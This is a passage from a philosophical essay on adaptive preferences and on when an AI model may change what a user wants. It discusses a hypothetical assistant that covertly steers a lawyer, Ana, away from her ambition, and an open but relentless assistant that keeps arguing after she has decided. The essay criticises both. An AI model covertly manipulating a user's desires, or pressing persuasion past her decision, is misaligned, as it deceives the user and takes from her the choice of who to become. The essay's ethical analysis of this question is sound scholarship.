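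Elizabeth Barnes raises a more serious worry. Many disabled people say they are glad to be as they are, or that disability has not made their lives worse. A common response is that they have adapted to a misfortune, so their testimony shows little. Barnes argues that this response is circular, since we call their preference adaptive only because we have already decided that disability is bad. In her view, we would not treat a preference for being a woman the same way, although women also face restricted options.

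Consulting people who became disabled as adults, and so have lived both ways, does not help much. If they report good lives, the sceptic will say that they have adapted too, and then no testimony could count against him. Khader warns against mistaking difference for deprivation in such cases, but her definition still requires a judgement about who is flourishing, and disabled people and their doctors sometimes disagree about that. A better reply to Barnes is that the argument should not rest on adaptation alone. There is independent evidence that illiteracy leaves Mina dependent on others to read a contract or a medicine label, and we can examine it without first deciding that her testimony is worthless.

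### Adaptive, discounted, changed

People who discuss these cases often skip two arguments they need. The first would show that others should discount an adaptive preference when deciding what they owe the person. The second would show that, if others should discount it, somebody may change it.

A man who can no longer run after an injury may come to prefer singing in a choir. His preference is adaptive in the broad sense, but a council deciding what to provide for him should ask about choirs rather than build him a running track. Mina's case differs because the people who would cite her preference are the ones who restricted her options. The village council can't defend the lack of a school by saying that women don't want one, when the lack of a school is why they don't want one. This holds even if Bruckner is right that her preference is rational and Terlazzo is right that her life is now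 better for her than the alternative.

It is possible to discount a preference without trying to change it. An employer still owes a fair wage to a worker who has grown used to low pay, but her colleagues would need further justification for trying to make her resent that pay. They would have to consider how they would do it, what might go wrong and whether she would agree to it. It is easy to claim to be correcting someone's desires, as conversion therapists did.

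Someone may also have reason to change a desire that is not adaptive. In Zinke's example, parents steer their daughter away from pop stardom because she can't sing. They want to change her desire because it has not adjusted to her options at all.

### Working with the person or widening her options

Khader thinks that public institutions should sometimes try to change adaptive preferences, using a method she calls deliberative perfectionism. The method is perfectionist because it relies on a conception of a flourishing life that doesn't depend on what each person wants. She keeps this conception vague and minimal so that people from different cultures can accept it for different reasons. The method is deliberative because outsiders use the conception only to decide where to start a conversation. With Mina, they would ask what she wants and what stands in her way, and refine their idea of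 a good life based on her answers. Then they would agree with her on both the aim and the means.

Khader also expects them to find that Mina already stands up for herself in some matters. She rejects the view, which she attributes to Sen and Nussbaum, that people with adaptive preferences generally fail to want what is good for them. Mina may bargain hard over the price of her eggs and still see no point in learning to read. An outsider can build on the bargaining, perhaps by asking who checks the trader's sums. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Cudd agrees that this matters but doubts that the earlier theorists missed it.

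This method answers much of the charge of paternalism, since it is hard to say that outsiders imposed a change Mina helped to design. It works less well where power is unequal. If the visitors can also pay for a well, Mina may agree with them about school to get the water. Khader also admits that some people don't want to flourish even after deliberation, and that these cases are difficult for her. Cudd suggests that outsiders could then argue that such preferences harm others by reinforcing oppression, for instance if Mina tells her daughters not to bother with reading. That may be a good reason to intervene, but the reason is no longer Mina's own good.

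The alternative is to build the school and leave Mina's desires alone. If she had only been making the best of a bad situation, she can now attend, and nobody had to judge her values. If she came to dislike schoolwork because she couldn't go to school, the dislike may well disappear once she can.

But an extra option can be of little use in practice. Khader criticises small loans to poor women for this reason, since a woman who earns money may face more violence at home. Cudd replies that this is a reason to tackle domestic violence as well, not to withhold the income. Mina would similarly need a husband who doesn't punish her for attending the school, and perhaps somebody to watch the children. Even then, the school will probably change what some women want. This seems less objectionable than persuasion, because they can attend for a week and see what they think. Where the two approaches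 compete, there is a good case for widening the options first, since we also learn whether any preference needed correcting.

### Ana's ambition

None of these accounts gives the assistant a reason to correct Ana's desire for partnership. She did not form it by adjusting to what she could get, since she probably won't get it. The desire is respectable, and it doesn't keep a working lawyer from a minimally good life unless her unhappiness becomes much worse than the case suggests. Her low chance of success is a reason for her to reconsider the goal, but only one among others. Some people keep pursuing an unlikely goal because giving it up would betray what they care about most.

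The preference the assistant would produce is more suspect than the one it would remove. Ana would come to prefer teaching because partnership was out of reach, without knowing that this was why. This is close to what happened to the fox, but the fox changed his own preference, so "manipulation" may be a better word than "adaptation" here. The influence also looks covert in Colburn's sense. If Ana noticed that the assistant let the conversation drop whenever she mentioned the promotion committee, she would probably distrust her new enthusiasm.

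Philosophers who judge a preference by its object would be less troubled, because teaching is a good thing to want and the new preference is not adaptive by Khader's definition. On Terlazzo's argument, teaching could even become the better life for Ana once she had changed. But a harmless result doesn't justify interfering, because on this view the assistant may correct only a faulty desire, and Ana's original desire was not faulty.

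The reason her chances are poor also matters. If the firm seldom promotes women with children, and Ana has two, the firm owes her a fair hearing whether or not she still wants it.

The view would favour the assistant's involvement if the facts were reversed. Suppose Ana had talked herself out of wanting partnership years ago because the firm had never promoted anyone like her, and the firm has since changed. The assistant could tell her about the change and ask whether partnership still doesn't appeal to her. In the actual case, the assistant could be equally open by telling her that her chances look poor and asking what she wants to do about it. If Ana then decided to care less about partnership and worked at it, she would be planning her own character, and even Elster would not object.

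## The view that the means of influence decide

An assistant that corrects only faulty desires has to know which desires are faulty. Some philosophers and AI researchers avoid that problem by judging a change only by how it comes about. On this view, it does not matter whether Ana ends up wanting partnership, teaching or something else, as long as the assistant influences her in an acceptable way.

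The researcher Nora Ammann argues for this view with two examples in *The Value Change Problem*, a 2023 series of forum posts. Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts, and comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so if Elsa's change is wrong and Daniel's is fine, the taste can't be the reason.

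The view also avoids the difficulty Voorhoeve raised for desire theorists, because someone who judges only the process doesn't have to choose between a person's values before a change and her values after it.

### Five criteria

Bypassing influence changes a person without working through her own assessment of reasons, and many people think it is the main thing to avoid. Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, counts an action as manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. An assistant would sufficiently engage this capacity if it asked Ana what she would be sorry to lose as a partner, and she realised that she is proudest of the lawyers she has trained. A subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without thinking would not, although such advertisements almost certainly don't work that well.

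Most influence falls in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. A patient deliberates in either case, but the wording can sway her even though both figures give her the same reason. Some manipulation depends on reasoning. A politician who fakes piety needs religious voters to infer that he shares their values. So influence isn't acceptable just because the person reasons, since someone else may have arranged for her to reason badly.

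Other writers put more weight on disclosure. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. By this definition, the assistant wouldn't be manipulating Ana if it told her that it thought she would be happier teaching and planned to raise the subject again. It does manipulate her in the original case, where it lets the subject of the promotion committee drop without explaining why. A line in the terms of service about supporting users' well-being wouldn't change this, since Ana needs to know what the assistant is trying to get her to want. But disclosure can't be enough to rule out manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people usually notice nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, and we still call them manipulative.

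Nagging may be less acceptable because it is hard to resist. Influence is more acceptable if the person can resist it. If a colleague invites Ana to help at a law school's mock trial, she can decline, or go once and never return. A colleague who sulks until she agrees is harder to refuse. Influence that weakens the ability to resist is worse still, for instance if the assistant led Ana to doubt her own judgment so that she relied on its advice. The trouble with this criterion is that the ability to resist varies between people and in the same person over time. Ana might dismiss a suggestion at lunchtime but find it hard to resist at midnight after a bad day, and the assistant often talks to her late in the evening.

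A change that the person can undo is less dangerous than a permanent one. Ana could teach for a term and then return to her cases. Arneson's pill is effectively permanent even if an antidote exists, because he would no longer want to take the antidote. If Ana recovers her ambition two years after the firm stopped considering her, she has undone the change in her desires but not its effect on her options. Still, many good changes are permanent, such as learning to read, so permanence alone doesn't count against a change.

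The remaining criterion is that the influencer should have no stake in the outcome. A retired partner who advises Ana to teach has nothing to gain, but an assistant that her firm pays for might well steer her the same way because contented associates don't leave when the firm passes them over. Thaler distinguishes nudges from "sludge", which serves the influencer's interests. But parents and friends usually have some stake in what we become, and a fanatic who wants nothing for himself can be a ruthless manipulator. A stake is a reason to distrust someone's advice, and disclosing it removes some of the danger.

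Of these criteria, only the requirement about reasons is meant to explain what makes a change the person's own. Disclosure, resistance and reversibility help her catch mistakes, and the absence of a stake in the outcome makes biased mistakes less likely. Each of these four probably has such obvious exceptions because it only guards against mistakes.

### How researchers combine them

Ammann thinks a change is legitimate largely to the extent that the person determines it herself and can slow, stop or redirect it while it is happening. Daniel could have given up on jazz at any concert. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult, but the cult then used methods that exploited her psychology and left her little control. Ammann also describes Finley, who had no view about jazz until a recommender system started showing them videos about it, and who was obsessed a few weeks later. Nobody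 coerced Finley, but the platform chose the videos largely for commercial reasons and may have encouraged compulsive watching. Ammann concludes that this change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

Unlike Finley, Daniel had an inkling that what he came to love, jazz, was worth loving. When someone acts on a value she can't yet fully grasp, the philosopher Agnes Callard calls her reason proleptic. In the partnership case, Ana hasn't wondered aloud whether she is really a teacher. If she had, an assistant that encouraged her to find out would be helping with something she had begun.

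Ammann accepts that judging influence by its process can rule out good outcomes. On her view, pressing a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful is illegitimate unless the people affected keep control of the change. She also warns against AI systems that block legitimate change. An assistant that always suggested hobbies to fit a user's existing tastes would make it harder for him to discover new ones. Ana's assistant would make a similar mistake if it classified her as an ambitious lawyer and showed her only advice on promotion.

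Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation. They offer criteria but no formal definitions. Drawing on Colburn's account of covert influence, they treat learning and deliberate character planning as acceptable, and induced addiction as unacceptable. They suggest that people have good reason to want methods of influence that are not manipulative, have their best interests in mind, and help them towards their goals. Only the first of these conditions is strictly about means. The condition about goals would also rule out most of the changes under debate, because an assistant that replaced Ana's deepest goal would not be helping her towards it, even if it acted openly.

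The most mathematical proposal comes from Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*. They assume that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, and ask how designers can keep that influence within bounds. A system would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being under five constraints:

- It must not put her immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values into too much conflict with one another.
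- She must not be too dissatisfied when she looks back at the end of the period.
- It must not move her preferences too far or too fast.
- It must not, on average, make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- The less certain it is about what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

The covert assistant could satisfy several of these constraints. Everything it tells Ana about her Friday afternoons may be true, and she would look back with approval. The constraint most likely to stop it is the limit on how far her preferences move. Kanwal and Tran measure the gap, at each moment, between the preferences they would expect her to have with the system and those they would expect under a reference policy, such as minimal intervention or, for educational software, a human tutor. The sum of the gaps must stay within a fixed limit, and so must each single gap.

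Suppose Ana's desire for partnership would stay at 10 without the assistant, and the assistant lowers it by 1 each month for six months. The monthly gaps are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which add up to 21. If the desire then stays at 4, each further month adds another 6, so a lasting change eventually uses up any budget. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit on single gaps to control how fast a desire changes, but their formula limits how far it changes. With a limit of 3, the assistant could change Ana's desire by 3 points overnight but not by 4 points over ten years.

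The formula also gives the same score to an honest argument and a hidden campaign if both move a person equally far, so it is better as a supplement to the criteria about means than as a replacement. Kanwal and Tran present it as a starting point and admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where a person's existing path reflects discrimination, addiction or violence. Mina's village had no school for girls, so staying close to the baseline would keep her close to what the village had taught her to want.

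### Influence without argument

People acquire many of their tastes and attachments without weighing reasons for them. Someone takes up climbing because her friends climb, or comes to love a piece of music because her flatmate plays it every morning. If a change in what someone wants were legitimate only when it worked through reasons, much of most people's characters would be illegitimate.

A defender could say that the flatmate wasn't trying to change anyone, but not that the same is true of the friend who buys a second concert ticket in the hope of making a convert. The friend, or an assistant, also can't excuse deliberate influence on the grounds that some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this excuse to that of a man on a crowded train who uses the inevitable bumping to knock a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. Kniess adds that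 the social environment shapes people's ends as well as their means. If inevitability justified guiding their means, it would also justify guiding their ends, which is more than Thaler and Sunstein want to defend.

Relaxing the criterion is more promising. In a paper on persuasive advertising, the philosopher Timothy Aylsworth argues that manipulating someone's desires is justifiable if she accepts, or would accept, the process that produced them. Most people who learned that a friend had bought the ticket hoping to convert them would be amused and keep enjoying the music. Ana would probably feel differently if she learned why her assistant never asked about the promotion committee. This version permits influence through habit, music and friendship without requiring anyone to argue. It also fits Franklin and colleagues' point that wanting one's preferences to pass the test of calm, informed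 reflection is itself a preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

The weak part is "would accept", because an assistant that had to predict Ana's reaction could easily predict the one that suited it. It should ask her if it can. If it avoids asking because she might refuse, it probably already expects her to refuse.

### The tireless arguer

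Now suppose the assistant is completely open. It tells Ana that it wants to persuade her to give up on partnership, and it gives only true and relevant reasons. She can end the conversation whenever she likes and change her mind later, and nobody profits from the result. But it never tires, it remembers everything she has told it, and it is better at arguing than anyone she knows. It seems to satisfy all five criteria, yet many people would say it dominates her.

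Part of the problem is repetition. Suppose each evening's conversation has an independent 2% chance of persuading Ana, and that once persuaded she stays persuaded. After 180 evenings there is a 97% chance that she has given up on partnership, although no single conversation put much pressure on her. If the assistant had spent the same evenings arguing for partnership with the same success, she would almost certainly have kept her ambition. Her reasons are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on which side the assistant chose.

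One reply is that Ana can't really resist such an arguer, so it fails the resistance criterion after all. This may be right, but it is hard to apply, because a brilliant teacher is also difficult to resist and we don't usually want her to teach worse. Another reply is to limit how much the assistant persuades, and a budget like Kanwal and Tran's would help with this. The assistant could bring up teaching once, and again only if Ana asked or her situation changed.

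A developer could also test whether an assistant persuades people through the merits of its reasons by having it argue for opposite conclusions with comparable users. If it succeeds about equally often on both sides, its skill explains the result better than the merits do. Much greater success on one side is some evidence that people are responding to the reasons, though they might instead share a bias toward that conclusion.

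*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) suggests judging a change by how the new value relates to the old one. The change may count as an improvement if the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one, or if it clarifies when each of two conflicting values should take priority. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as ways of respecting the person she is talking to. Ana might similarly decide that she had wanted to be excellent at something and had let the firm define excellence for her. This is more than a new ranking, because she can explain what was wrong with the old one. But a skilled arguer could also supply that explanation. Counsellors who use motivational interviewing, which draws out a client's own reasons for changing, face a similar worry when they choose which reasons to draw out. The paper lists how to tell genuine moral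 assistance from subtle manipulation as an open research question.

A friend who argues with Ana every week is less worrying than an assistant that does the same, partly because Ana can also change the friend. The friend gets tired, has other things to do, and sometimes loses the argument. Limits on persistence would give an assistant some of the restraint that friends have by nature.

### Hanna's defence of preference shaping

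In *Libertarian Paternalism, Manipulation, and the Shaping of Preferences* (2015) and again in a 2018 book, the philosopher Jason Hanna argues that critics of paternalism are too quick to call it manipulative. He thinks the charge is most plausible against preference-shaping paternalism, which influences behaviour by shaping a person's desires. But a manipulator typically makes someone's deliberation worse, by leading her to act on bad reasons or ignore relevant considerations. If a cafeteria places healthy food where people will notice it, customers may respond better to reasons they already have. Hanna concludes that most of the methods Thaler and Sunstein favour are not manipulative, and that even subliminal messages pose no special problem for a defender of paternalism.

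This is a serious challenge to the criterion about reasons, since it allows influence that the person never assesses, provided it leaves her responding to better reasons. It works best where everyone agrees what the good reasons are, as with food and health, but whether Ana has better reasons to teach or to keep trying for partnership is in dispute. If she has been too preoccupied with the committee to think about anything else, drawing her attention to her Fridays might improve her deliberation. But if the assistant gets her to forget a promotion she still has some chance of winning, it leads her to ignore something relevant, and by Hanna's own account it probably manipulates her.

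In his review of Hanna's book *In Our Best Interest*, the philosopher Andrew Cohen accepts that Hanna is right if all that matters is whether people comply with the best reasons. But he argues that a person may reasonably want to make her own choices and bear the consequences, even when someone else could get her a better result. She does not want to fail, but she would rather be free to fail than be denied the choice. For her, a gain in welfare that she didn't consent to doesn't count in favour of interfering at all. Critics of nudging whom Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* accept some open paternalism, such as seat-belt laws, but suspect that shaping people's choices may be more insidious than openly restricting them.

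### What rules would allow

Legislators can judge influence by its means, its results or both. Franklin and colleagues quote the 2021 draft of Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which would have prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. The draft would have allowed open, beneficial reshaping, which is neither subliminal nor harmful. It would probably also have allowed covert reshaping that benefited the person, because it banned subliminal techniques only where they caused harm. Ana would have had to argue that losing an ambition without knowing why is itself a psychological harm. The EU reworded the article before adopting the Act, so the draft illustrates how a harm test works but is not a guide to current law.

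Developers also set rules for their own systems. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules. Anthropic thinks clear rules make most sense where errors are very costly, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. By that reasoning, the model can use its judgment about openly encouraging Ana to consider teaching, but there is a good case for a clear rule against covertly changing what she wants. She can't correct a misjudgment she doesn't know about, and a firm that wanted docile associates would have a strong incentive to convince the model that they needed changing for their own good.

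A harm test would allow the covert assistant to go ahead if it was right about Ana, whereas a firm rule against covert reshaping would forbid it either way. Someone who thinks the means of influence decide whether it is acceptable should prefer the firm rule, and accept that it will sometimes prevent a change that would have been good for the person.

### Ana and the open assistant

On this view, the assistant in the partnership case acts wrongly, and Ana's later contentment doesn't change that. It chooses what to draw her attention to without giving her its reasons, and it hides what it is trying to do. She can't resist a campaign she hasn't noticed, and by the time she could reverse its effects, the firm may have stopped considering her. The assistant would still be acting wrongly if it had no stake in the outcome and teaching really was the better life for her.

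The assistant could still tell Ana openly what it thinks. If that conversation eventually led her to give up her ambition of making partner, which she had held since law school, the change would be legitimate even though she had wanted partnership for its own sake. It would be legitimate even if she became a bored and mediocre teacher, since on this view the result doesn't count. If she heard the assistant out and still wanted partnership, it should go back to helping her prepare for the committee.

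## The view that only the person may choose who to become

Someone who cares only about the means would let an honest assistant talk Ana out of her ambition. Others think that even honest talk can take from her the decision about what sort of person to become. Their arguments grew out of work on transformative experiences, such as having a child or emigrating, which change both what people know and what they value. In a 2014 book that drew wide attention to these experiences, the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that nobody can choose them rationally in the usual way.

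### Paul's vampires

In *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. You would gain immortality, speed and strength, but you would have to drink the blood of humanely farmed animals. In a version on the Oxford University Press blog, you would also have to avoid sunlight and sleep in a coffin. All your friends have become vampires and love it. When you ask what is so good about it, they say they can't explain it to a mere human.

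Villiger (2024) explains in *Transformative Experience* that Paul starts from a standard picture of rational choice. For each option, you work out how good each possible outcome would be, multiply that value by the outcome's probability and add up the results. You then choose the option with the highest total.

Paul argues that you can't compare the value of becoming a vampire with the value of staying human. Part of the value of a vampire's life is what it would be like to live it, which she calls its subjective value. She thinks you have to imagine the life to assess this, and you can't because you have never experienced anything of the kind. You know some other facts, such as that you would never die, but the part you can't imagine might be good or bad enough to outweigh them all.

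Even if you could imagine the life, becoming a vampire would change what you care about. You may find drinking blood disgusting as a human and delicious as a vampire. You would have to decide whether to judge the choice by your human values or your vampire values, but the standard picture assumes you have only one set.

Paul suggests deciding by whether you want to discover what being a vampire is like, whether or not it turns out well. Villiger reports that few philosophers accepted this. If the unknown part of the experience can outweigh everything you do know, it can presumably outweigh the value of discovery too. Paul's answer is also little help to someone choosing between two transformative experiences, since either would be a discovery.

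### Asking people who have done it

Most people facing such a choice would ask someone who has already made it. Harman (2015) defends relying on such testimony in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, using the example of a box. Many people have opened it, and all report an amazing experience unlike anything they had expected. They don't seem deluded, and their lives seem more fulfilling than before. Harman thinks you could know from this that opening the box is worthwhile, without knowing what the experience is like. If everyone had come away miserable, you could rationally leave the box shut.

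She also doubts that parenthood, the standard real-life example, is as mysterious as the box. Before she had a child, she had loved a much younger sister and watched a close friend raise a baby, and loving her own child felt much as she had imagined. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which Villiger cites, gives her some support. It found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones, though they might predict both badly.

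Harman warns that testimony can mislead. A mother who loves her son will reasonably be glad that she had him, even if her life would have gone better without children. Her reasons therefore matter. If she says only that she can't bear the thought of a world without him, she is expressing an attachment. If she considers how parenthood made her life better and worse, her opinion is better evidence about whether someone else should have children.

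The vampires could pass this test and still leave you unable to decide. If they list the costs and benefits fairly, but count the taste of blood as a great benefit and the loss of sunlight as no cost, they have told you only how good the life is by vampire standards. Harman's examples assume that one life can be better for a person than another even if she would be glad to have led either, and honest witnesses can report which is better. But if a life is good only by the standards of the person living it, you still need a way to choose between standards. Testimony therefore answers Paul's point about imagination better than her point about changing values.

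Paul has since accepted that testimony can sometimes make such a choice rational, but she thinks the choice is then usually inauthentic, because you no longer make it from your own point of view. She allows an exception where science can predict the result very accurately. For example, you can authentically refuse heroin without first finding out what it is like.

### Pettigrew's weighted average

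In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) addresses the problem of changing values by treating a person as a group of selves who exist at different times and may want different things. The present self should decide on behalf of the group. She should score each outcome by a weighted average of the values that her past, present and future selves give it, then choose the option with the highest expected score, using her present beliefs about how likely each outcome is.

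One of his examples is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Conservation work suits her present values. Police work would frustrate her at first, but she would probably come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation work does now. Suppose she now rates conservation work 7 and police work 4. If she joins the police, her future self will rate police work 8. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay the same and she will still rate it 7.

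If we ignore her past selves and weight her present and future selves equally, police work averages 6, so she should choose conservation. If her present self gets less than a quarter of the weight, police work scores higher. So the rule doesn't settle much until we know the weights. In a later chapter, *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) asks whether the deciding self should count for more, whether past selves must count at all, and whether some selves deserve more weight than others. Counting past selves is especially awkward. Another of his characters, Blandine, wanted for years to be a musician but now wants only to study physics. If her past selves counted in proportion to how long they lasted, she might have to join a band she has no interest in.

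The scores also need a common scale, and the result can depend on how much detail someone uses to describe the outcomes. In an example about adopting a child called Sophie, Pettigrew gets a score of 2 for adopting and 1 for not adopting. When he treats Sophie becoming an introvert and Sophie becoming an extrovert as separate outcomes, the score for adopting falls to 0. He thinks this problem can be solved.

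The rule can also cover nudging. Thaler and Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if people approve of it by their own judgement. Paul and Sunstein later noticed that transformative experiences are a problem for this test, and Pettigrew gives an extreme case. He imagines that he firmly opposes adopting a child, but his government pushes him into it with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad of the nudge even after he learns how it worked. The nudge passes the test because only his new values count.

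A weighted average seems to do better. Suppose he now gives his childless life 8 and adoption 1, and would give adoption 9 once he had the child. With equal weights, adoption scores 5, which is less than 8, so the government should leave him alone. But if his present self gets only a tenth of the weight, adoption scores 8.2 and the nudge is acceptable again, even if it uses subliminal messages. A government that wanted more adoptions could easily find a reason to prefer those weights.

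The rule gives Ana little protection. We supposed earlier that she would score 4 if the assistant left her ambition alone, and that her later self would give the teaching life 9 but her earlier self only 3. With equal weights, teaching scores 6, and Ana keeps her ambition only if her earlier self gets more than five-sixths of the weight. She might accept this result if she had set the weights herself. But deciding how much her future self should count is a large part of deciding who to become, and if the assistant sets the weights, it makes that decision for her.

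### The right to find out

In *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, Akhlaghi (2022) asks when one person may try to stop another from making a transformative choice. He considers Siavash, who is thinking of leaving a well-paid city job to become a schoolteacher. His best friend, Shireen, wonders whether to stop him. She could point out that he has expensive tastes. But she doesn't know whether he would still have them as a teacher, and even if she did, she would have to choose between the interests of the present and future Siavash.

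Akhlaghi concludes that Shireen's permission to interfere can't depend on whether teaching would be good for Siavash. He also rejects the view that nobody may ever interfere, because we may obviously stop someone who wants to find out what a killing spree is like. He proposes a moral right to revelatory autonomy, which is the right to decide for oneself to make a transformative choice and discover through it how one's life will go and who one will become. Other people have a duty not to interfere unless something outweighs that right.

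He bases the right on the value of making oneself. Siavash can't control who he will become as a teacher, because he can't foresee it, but he can choose to find out. He can then see the person he becomes as partly his own work. The right is stronger when a choice is more likely to change someone's core values, so it takes a much better reason to interfere with going to university than with eating a first cheeseburger.

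Shireen's ignorance is a good reason for her to be careful, but in the partnership case we have assumed that the assistant is right about Ana. If the assistant still wrongs Ana, the reason must be that the decision was hers.

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, agree that people interfere in these choices far too readily, but they don't think a new right explains why. They argue that the right can't hold for many transformative choices, and that it would hold for many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. The killing spree may illustrate the first problem, since it seems odd to say that the killer has a right to find out who he would become and that his victims' lives merely outweigh it. A mother of two who wants a third child illustrates the second. She will probably learn little about parenthood from having another, yet it would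 be just as wrong for her brother to stop her as it would have been the first time.

They also deny that Akhlaghi's view deals better than its rivals with what nobody can know in advance. This seems right, at least where the only person at risk is the one choosing. To judge whether a harm outweighs Siavash's right, Shireen has to estimate how bad the harm would be for him, and his values may have changed by the time it happens. These objections count against a special right for transformative choices but are compatible with a more general right to run one's own life, which could protect Siavash just as well.

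### The right to stay as one is

Siavash wants to change, but Ana doesn't. In *Don't Tell Me to Change*, Silver (2026) argues that people also have a right to decline a transformative experience, even one that would leave them better off. He imagines Samuel, a strong seventeen-year-old student who could skip his last year of school and go straight to university. Silver thinks Samuel's parents would wrong him by forcing him to go, even if going were the smarter decision and would make him happier.

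In a more dramatic example, a man from the future demands that Sarah Connor, the heroine of *The Terminator*, conceive a son who will save humanity. Silver accepts that she may be morally required to have the child, but he thinks the demand would still wrong her, because meeting it would mean giving up a right as well as bearing a burden.

Silver argues that a person's right to stay the same doesn't depend on how good the life she has made is. In his view, people need some history of shaping themselves to have values of their own rather than urges that happen to move them. A person can shape herself by trying something new or by standing by what she has already made of herself. If others could override her refusal to change whenever they had found her a better life, they would disregard her part in making the one she has.

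The need for some authorship doesn't by itself give Samuel a veto over every change, because he would still have some authorship of his life if his parents sent him to university a year early. Silver could answer that almost any single interference looks harmless by that standard, but that a person subjected to all of them would have little authorship left.

The argument is harder to apply to someone whose present values were formed badly. If a man freely devoted himself to money and became cold and dull, he keeps the right to choose who to become, since his choices were his own. If he became a bully, Silver thinks he may forfeit that right, because his way of life violates other people's rights. But Mina's lack of interest in schooling came from other people's restrictions, not from a bad choice of her own.

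Silver bases the right on a person's past autonomy, and he accepts that someone who has only just become autonomous may not have it. She hasn't yet shaped her own values, so forcing her to change doesn't override anything she has made. By the same reasoning, the right gives little protection to Mina's attitude to school. The philosopher David Enoch argues that preferences shaped by injustice are less autonomous, and that this affects the reasons against interfering with them.

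This result is uncomfortable because the people who had the least say in forming their values would also have the least protection against anyone who wanted to reshape those values. We would also be tempted to decide that anyone who disagrees with us had a bad upbringing.

Mina has some defence even on Silver's terms. By thirty-five she has trained with the midwife and brought up her daughters, and much of her outlook is now her own work. More importantly, nobody else is entitled to choose her new attitude just because she didn't choose her old one. An attitude from an outsider would be no more her own work than the one the village gave her. If she has had too little say in who she is, she needs more choices, such as a school she can attend or ignore. Her present ability to decide would therefore be a better basis for the right than where her values came from, though this departs from Silver's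 account.

Silver suspects that his right and Akhlaghi's may be aspects of one more general right. Together they protect Ana whether she wants to leave the law for teaching or stay. People who accept both therefore object to somebody else deciding on a change, not to the change itself. The same goes for Arneson's pill. If Arneson swallowed it knowing what it would do, he might be foolish, but the decision would have been his. A friend who dissolved it in his coffee would have wronged him, even if he was much more satisfied afterwards. Whether Arneson could authorise the friend in advance is a separate question.

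### Whether advice is interference

Akhlaghi counts rational persuasion as a form of interference, along with force, coercion and manipulation. Shireen respects Siavash's ability to reason when she argues with him, but she may still fail to respect his right to decide. She might argue so early or forcefully that he never gets to think it through for himself, or talk as if she knew what teaching would be like for him. Akhlaghi says, in an account by the University of Cambridge, that giving factual information can be justified when someone asks for it.

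Opinions should be allowed as well as facts because, if Harman is right, the opinions of people who have lived a certain life are some of the best evidence about whether to try it. A former partner who tells Ana "I hated it, and here is why" helps her decide. If he tells her that she will hate it too, he claims to know more than he does. If he says so every week after she has made up her mind, he is trying to decide for her.

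So advice becomes interference when the adviser keeps pressing after the person has decided. This is a simpler objection to the tireless arguer than the view about means could give. Once Ana has heard the case for teaching and turned it down, the assistant should stop trying to persuade her, however good its reasons are.

Unrequested advice needs more care, but a complete ban would be too strict. If the assistant learned that Ana's firm had stopped promoting anyone from her department, it should tell her without being asked. It should also explain how it knows what it tells her. An assistant has never been a partner or a teacher, but it can describe how such moves turned out for other lawyers. If it could predict Ana's own future as accurately as scientists can predict the effects of heroin, even Paul might let her rely on the prediction, but the assistant would have to share it with her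 first.

### The decision Ana never made

On this view, the assistant wrongs Ana. It changes what she wants before she has considered whether to change, so she has no chance to object. It would still wrong her if it were as open as the tireless arguer but carried on after she objected.

The change may not be transformative in Paul's sense. Ana already trains junior lawyers, so she may already know much of what teaching is like. The change is also gradual, though Villiger notes that some philosophers count slow, cumulative changes as transformative. If Ana's right covered only unfamiliar experiences, an assistant could choose a new ambition for her without violating that right, as long as she already knew something about it. This absurd result is another reason to prefer a general right to decide what to care about.

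Ana's later contentment doesn't outweigh this right, any more than Samuel's greater happiness would have justified his parents. A serious danger might outweigh it. Akhlaghi thinks we may stop a friend from gratuitously maiming himself, and if Ana became suicidal over the promotion list, the assistant would have good reason to step in. But it should do so by helping her get treatment, which doesn't require it to choose a new career for her.

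If the assistant follows this view, Ana may spend ten more unhappy years trying for partnership, when it could have spared her most of them. Some people will think this is too much unhappiness to allow, especially since she would have thanked the assistant afterwards.

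## The view that later approval can justify a change

People in the fifth group think that if Ana would approve of what the assistant did, her approval can make it permissible, even though it comes after the change. Parents often appeal to a similar idea when they tell a child who hates practising the piano that she will thank them one day. Since the 1970s a few philosophers have tried to turn this everyday thought into a theory of consent.

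### The parent's wager

In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin describes a parent who restricts a child as betting that the child will later see the wisdom of the restriction. He calls this future-oriented consent, because it concerns what the child will come to welcome. Dworkin introduces it as a limit on parents' power. Parents have a duty to protect a child who can't judge his own interests, but they may not impose restrictions that he would never come to accept. For adults, Dworkin mostly asks instead what restrictions fully rational people would agree to as insurance against their own weakness and ignorance.

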